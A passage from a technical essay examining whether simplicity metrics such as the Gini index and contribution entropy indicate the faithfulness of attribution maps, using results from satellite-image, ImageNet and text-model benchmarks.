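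Chanin also compared twelve SAEs that differed only slightly in design. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the designs better than chance, and the description score was not one of them. In another comparison, two other measures in the same benchmark, when calculated by removing 500 latents at a time, fell as the SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would look best on them.

As with eMPRT, a score can be consistent without being valid. Chanin checked several other measures on artificial data with known features, but could not check description scores this way because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

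### Token entropy and the entropy of an attribution map

These results are hard to compare with those for attribution maps because the two use different kinds of entropy. Contribution entropy measures how the attribution for one output is spread across one input's features, while token entropy measures how one latent's activation is spread across the vocabulary over many passages.

A latent's entropy over positions can be low while its token entropy is high, or the reverse. Suppose a latent activates equally on eight different surnames, one in each of eight passages, and nowhere else. Its entropy over positions is 0 because all the activation in each passage is at one position, but its token entropy is 3 bits. A latent that activates equally on the word "the" at eight positions in a single passage has an entropy over positions of 3 bits and a token entropy of 0.

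Histogram entropy, which eMPRT uses, instead depends on how varied the attribution values are. A latent's activation also isn't an attribution, since a latent can be strongly active without affecting the model's output.

The procedures also differ. In a randomisation test for attribution maps, only the network changes, not the explanation method. Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each version of the model, and each SAE adapted to whatever structure the activations had. A random image classifier can have a noisy gradient map because nothing smooths the gradient. But an SAE trained on a random language model can pick out the tokens, which are the clearest structure left.

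The fall in token entropy is therefore evidence against the assumption that explanations in general become more complex when a network loses what it has learned, but it does not show that attribution maps become simpler after randomisation.

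## Whether simpler attribution maps are more faithful

Simpler maps could still be more faithful in most real cases, despite counterexamples such as the two linear models. Several recent benchmarks have scored the same attribution maps on both complexity and faithfulness, so we can check whether this is true.

How well a complexity score indicates an attribution map's faithfulness may depend on whether researchers are comparing different methods on one network, one method on different networks, or one method's maps of different images.

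### A forest that fills the picture

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* tested five attribution methods on satellite images: Occlusion, LIME, GradCAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference in output between an image and a baseline back to the pixels. The networks labelled each image with the kinds of land it showed, such as forest or farmland, and one kind often filled most of the image.

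For an image that showed almost nothing but forest, the Occlusion map highlighted the forest evenly and had a Gini index of 0.08. The LRP map highlighted one small area and had a Gini index of 0.47, so it was much simpler by that measure. The researchers call the LRP map compact but misleading and point out that the Occlusion map is easy to read even though it highlights nearly every pixel.

They judged the maps by where the forest was, not by what the network used. A network might recognise a forest from one small patch, in which case the LRP map could be the faithful one. The Occlusion map's evenness also comes partly from the settings. The method covered one 50 by 50 pixel square at a time in a 120 by 120 pixel image and scored each pixel by averaging over all the squares that contained it, which smooths the map whatever the network does.

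Sparseness is hard to compare across images. If a correct map gives equal attribution to every pixel of the class and none to the rest, its Gini index is 1 minus the fraction of the image that the class covers. A forest covering 95 per cent of the image gets 0.05, while a lake covering 10 per cent gets 0.90, although both maps are correct.

Large classes can also lower the scores on faithfulness tests. When many parts of an image show the same kind of land, the network can still recognise it after some of those parts are removed. In one farmland image, the network's confidence was still 0.98 after the researchers removed the 10% of pixels that GradCAM scored highest. A faithful map of a large class may therefore look both complex and unfaithful, so complexity and faithfulness scores could correlate across images even if all the maps were equally good.

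### How reliable the metrics were

The Berlin group tested ten evaluation metrics with MetaQuantus, the procedure that Hedström and colleagues used to assess eMPRT. The table shows each metric's average reliability over three sets of satellite images, where 1 is perfect.

| Metric | Property | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.79 |
| Average Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.68 |
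| eMPRT | Randomisation | 0.68 |
| Contribution entropy | Complexity | 0.63 |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | 0.60 |
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.60 |
| Gini index | Complexity | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Faithfulness | 0.56 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Match with labelled land | 0.52 |
| Top-K Intersection | Match with labelled land | 0.51 |

The researchers recommend robustness and randomisation metrics, and they warn that complexity metrics are unreliable when one class covers much of the image. The averages only partly support this advice. One complexity metric, contribution entropy, was more reliable than both faithfulness metrics and Random Logit, a randomisation metric that compares the maps for two different classes.

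The complexity metrics lost points mainly for how they responded when the group disturbed an image or a network enough to change the prediction. Under MetaQuantus, a metric should give worse scores after such a disturbance, so a complexity metric should show that the maps have become more complex. The complexity metrics may therefore have lost points because maps do not reliably become more complex when a network's prediction changes, rather than because the metrics measure complexity badly.

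The researchers say that their procedure tests reliability and cannot establish whether a metric is valid.

### Complexity and faithfulness on satellite images

The Berlin group measured faithfulness in two ways. The Faithfulness Estimate removes pixels and checks whether the output falls most when the removed pixels have high attributions. IROF removes segments of the image, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls.

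The paper gives average scores for each method but does not correlate complexity with faithfulness. The rank correlations below are calculated from those averages. A positive number means that methods with simpler maps tended to score as more faithful.

| Measures compared | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index and Faithfulness Estimate | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
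| Gini index and IROF | 0.70 | −0.53 | 0.46 |
| Contribution entropy and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.41 | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| Contribution entropy and IROF | −0.30 | −0.37 | 0.21 |

Five of the twelve correlations are positive and seven are negative. With only five methods, a correlation would have to be 1 or −1 to be statistically significant, so none shows a relationship in either direction. Some of the rankings also depend on tiny differences. On DeepGlobe, for example, the five methods' IROF scores ranged only from 0.65 to 0.68.

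A method can score well on faithfulness and badly on simplicity. Occlusion had the highest Faithfulness Estimate of the five methods on two of the three sets of images, but the lowest Gini index on all three.

### Eleven methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) allows a better test because its benchmark is larger. It compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and seven transformers of various designs. Eleven of the methods worked on all eight networks.

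The group measured sparseness with the Gini index and faithfulness with the Faithfulness Estimate. They did not correlate the two either, but the correlation can again be calculated from their averages. The middle column of the table uses all eleven methods, and the last column uses only the six that produce a separate gradient-based score for each pixel.

| Network | Eleven methods | Six gradient methods |
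|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.69 | −0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.61 | −0.20 |
| Swin-B | 0.04 | −0.43 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| MaxViT-S | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | −0.62 | −0.83 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | −0.45 | −0.43 |

With all eleven methods included, the correlation between sparsity and faithfulness is negative on five networks and averages −0.25. On ResNet-50, the methods with sparser maps scored clearly worse on faithfulness. On the transformers, the correlation ranges from moderately negative to slightly positive. Choosing the method with the sparsest maps would therefore have been a poor strategy in this benchmark.

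LIME had the sparsest maps on seven of the eight networks, but on four its Faithfulness Estimate was negative, meaning higher attributions went with smaller drops in the output. RISE had the most diffuse maps on every network, yet its Faithfulness Estimate was positive on seven and the best on three.

RISE may have low sparseness partly because of how it computes its scores. It gives each pixel the average class probability over the randomly covered copies of the image in which that pixel is visible. If these averages were spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.56, the Gini index would be about 0.02. Subtracting 0.50 from every pixel's score would raise the index to 0.33 without changing the order of the pixels or the Faithfulness Estimate. Nishankar and colleagues say they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed such an offset, but the sparseness values they report for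 RISE, between 0.02 and 0.04, are surprisingly low for rescaled maps.

They also warn that the Gini index can reflect a map's resolution, since LIME scores whole segments and GradCAM uses a coarse grid. Enlarging a map doesn't change the index, but coarse and fine methods differ in other ways that can affect it. Comparing just the six gradient methods avoids this problem and also leaves out RISE and LIME. The correlations are still negative on five networks and average −0.23.

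### Sparse maps in the wrong place

GradCAM's maps were sparser on EfficientViT-B2 than on ResNet-50, with a Gini index of 0.75 compared with 0.60. The group measured how much of the attribution fell inside outlines that people had drawn around the object in each photograph. The share was 58 per cent on ResNet-50 but only 27 per cent on EfficientViT-B2, while a random map would have put 18 per cent there. The highlighted areas often lay in the corners and the background.

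Nishankar and colleagues treat this as a failure of GradCAM. They suggest that the network's form of attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell of the grid, so a bright cell no longer corresponds to one part of the image. To support this, they measured the strength of the last feature map and found that it varied from place to place about half as much as in Swin-B.

However, a map that outlines the object does not necessarily show what the network uses. GradCAM's Faithfulness Estimate on EfficientViT-B2 was 0.11, the third best of the eleven methods. The network may use the background, or the faithfulness score may be wrong. The sparseness score can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't depend on where the attribution lies.

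### One method on different networks

Complexity might be a better guide when the method stays the same and the network changes. One can check this with the same averages by correlating each method's sparseness with its Faithfulness Estimate across the eight networks.

The correlation is positive for eight of the eleven methods and averages 0.19, so this comparison slightly favours sparse maps, whereas the comparison between methods slightly counted against them. Both averages are close to zero. With only eight networks, a single method's correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Only RISE exceeds this, at 0.75, but its Gini index hardly varies between networks. LIME has a fairly strong correlation in the opposite direction, at −0.62.

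Differences between networks are also hard to interpret. The networks vary in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and some may cope with damaged images better than others. A network could therefore have sparser maps and higher faithfulness scores for unrelated reasons.

### Making a gradient map simpler

A more direct test is to change the complexity of a method's maps on the same network and see whether their faithfulness changes too. The benchmark includes three methods that modify the plain gradient: SmoothGrad, gradient times input and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of the image.

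| Change to the gradient map | Networks with sparser maps | Networks with a higher Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| VarGrad | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Gradient times input | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

VarGrad and gradient times input produced sparser maps than the plain gradient, but their maps were nearly always less faithful. SmoothGrad produced less sparse maps, and these were usually less faithful too. In these cases, a change in sparseness did not predict how faithfulness would change.

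The three methods change more than how sparse the map is. Gradient times input, for instance, measures something different from the plain gradient, as the four-pixel bird classifier showed. A test of sparseness alone would have to vary sparseness while keeping everything else about the map the same.

Another way to get simpler maps is to change the network, as Chalasani and colleagues did with adversarial training, but this also changes what a faithful map should look like. The same caution applies to Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, although its results were more favorable to clean maps.

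### Documents and pairs of sentences

Benchmarks on text give simple explanations somewhat more support. Saifullah and colleagues ranked their 13 methods for document models on simplicity and faithfulness. Raw attention, Occlusion and feature ablation ranked among the highest on both. LIME also ranked among the highest for simplicity, and Integrated Gradients for faithfulness. KernelSHAP, the most complex method, did poorly on the other criteria too, except for one test of whether the attributions add up to the right total.

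So three methods appear in both groups of four. If the rankings were unrelated, an overlap of three or more would happen about 5 per cent of the time. But Occlusion and feature ablation are closely related, since both replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. Their success is therefore weaker evidence than the success of two unrelated methods would be.

The complexity ranking also includes effective complexity, which rewards methods for ranking the right features highest. The two rankings may therefore overlap partly because both depend on faithfulness.

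LIME was simple but not among the four most faithful methods, while Integrated Gradients was faithful but complex, spreading importance over the whole document. In some examples, Integrated Gradients gave a word's text a positive attribution and its position on the page a negative one, and the two nearly cancelled when the researchers added them for display. The complexity scores treat text and position as separate features, so both attributions add to the score even though their sum is close to zero.

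Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared types of explanation for models that read two texts together, either to decide whether one sentence follows from another or to check a claim against evidence. Some explanations scored single tokens, some scored pairs of tokens with one from each text, and some scored pairs of longer phrases.

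The number of possible items differs greatly between these types. With 12 tokens in one text and 8 in the other, there are 20 single tokens but 96 pairs, so the maximum contribution entropy is 3.00 for tokens and 4.56 for pairs. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers computed entropy over the same number of top-scoring items for each type.

The study measured faithfulness by whether the model's answer changed when the most important tokens were removed, and by whether it stayed the same when only those tokens were kept. Explanations with single tokens did best on the removal test, and explanations with pairs of phrases did best on the keeping test. Explanations with pairs of tokens were the most complex, as measured by entropy, and did not do best on either test.

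This mildly supports simple explanations, but it compares only three types, which differ in many ways besides entropy. Single tokens and phrases also each did best on different tests, so a researcher could not have used low entropy to choose between them.

### How much the faithfulness scores can show

A weak correlation between complexity and faithfulness could also result from poor measurement of faithfulness. Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero according to the formula

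observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the proportion of a score's variation that reflects real differences. Suppose the complexity scores have no error, but only 30 per cent of the variation in the faithfulness scores is real. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.33, which could easily go unnoticed among eleven methods.

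The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows signs of such error. The ranking of methods by sparseness was very consistent across networks, but the ranking by Faithfulness Estimate was much less so. GradCAM's Faithfulness Estimate, for example, was 0.23 on ResNet-50 but −0.09 on MaxViT-S. After correction for multiple tests, the differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance.

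Their other faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Correlation, did not distinguish between the methods at all. It removed 224 random pixels at a time, less than half a per cent of an image's 50,176 pixels, so the output probably changed very little. The metric is therefore almost useless for testing the link between complexity and faithfulness.

Random error can hide a correlation, but systematic error can create or reverse one. The benchmark may have introduced a systematic error when it converted all attributions to absolute values before scoring them. In the bird classifier, the map (2, −1, 0, 0) correctly gives how much the output falls when each pixel turns black, so its correlation with those changes is 1. Taking absolute values gives (2, 1, 0, 0), which lowers the correlation to 0.62. Methods with signed attributions, such as LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, could lose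 points this way. These three also produce sparse maps, so the lost points could account for some of the negative correlations.

Another problem is that some faithfulness tests closely resemble the methods they evaluate. Feature ablation scores a word by replacing it with a neutral value and recording the change in the output. The document benchmark's version of the Faithfulness Estimate replaces the same word with the same value and checks whether the score matches the change, so feature ablation is almost certain to do well. If its maps are also simple, simpler maps will appear to be more faithful.

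The choice of replacement matters too, as it did in the breast MRI experiment by Poolpol and colleagues. The Berlin group found a similar problem in satellite images, where covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised the network's confidence in farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. The reliability of IROF on BigEarthNet ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the replacement values and whether the most or least important segments were removed first.

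Because of these weaknesses, the benchmarks cannot rule out a real link between simplicity and faithfulness. They do show that there is currently no good evidence for using complexity as a substitute for faithfulness, at least when choosing among methods.

### Maps whose quality is known in advance

One way around unreliable faithfulness tests is to use maps that are certain to be wrong. The Berlin group included maps of uniform random numbers, which had nothing to do with the network. These maps ranked below those from the five real methods on contribution entropy, the Gini index and both faithfulness metrics, for all three sets of images.

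eMPRT did not rank them last on any set without a tie, even though it was among the more reliable metrics. Random maps scored higher than LRP on BigEarthNet, higher than LIME and Occlusion on DeepGlobe, and higher than LIME on Five Billion Pixels. Random Logit even gave them the best score of all, because two unrelated noise maps look very different. Complexity scores were therefore better than either randomisation metric at recognising this particular kind of bad map.

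However, the result depends on the kind of bad map. A map that highlighted one random pixel would be as uninformative as uniform noise but would get the best complexity score.

The choice of control can reverse the correlation between complexity and faithfulness, so a study could appear to confirm or refute the value of simple maps depending on which control it includes. Among the five real methods, the correlation between the Gini index and the Faithfulness Estimate was about −0.2 on each set of images. Including the uniform noise raises it to about 0.3. Including the single random pixel instead would lower it to about −0.5, assuming that the pixel scored below the real methods on faithfulness.

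A better test would use images for which researchers know the correct map. Nishankar and colleagues list six benchmarks, two of which, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, use artificial images. According to their comparison, CLEVR-XAI measures whether maps highlight the right place, FunnyBirds measures both this and faithfulness, and none of the six measures sparseness.

Researchers could add complexity scores to such a benchmark, but the images would need to vary in how much of the picture the network has to use. If every label depended on one small object, sparse maps would usually be correct, and the Gini index would look like a good measure of faithfulness. If the labels depended on the texture of the whole background, the wrong maps would score higher on the same index.
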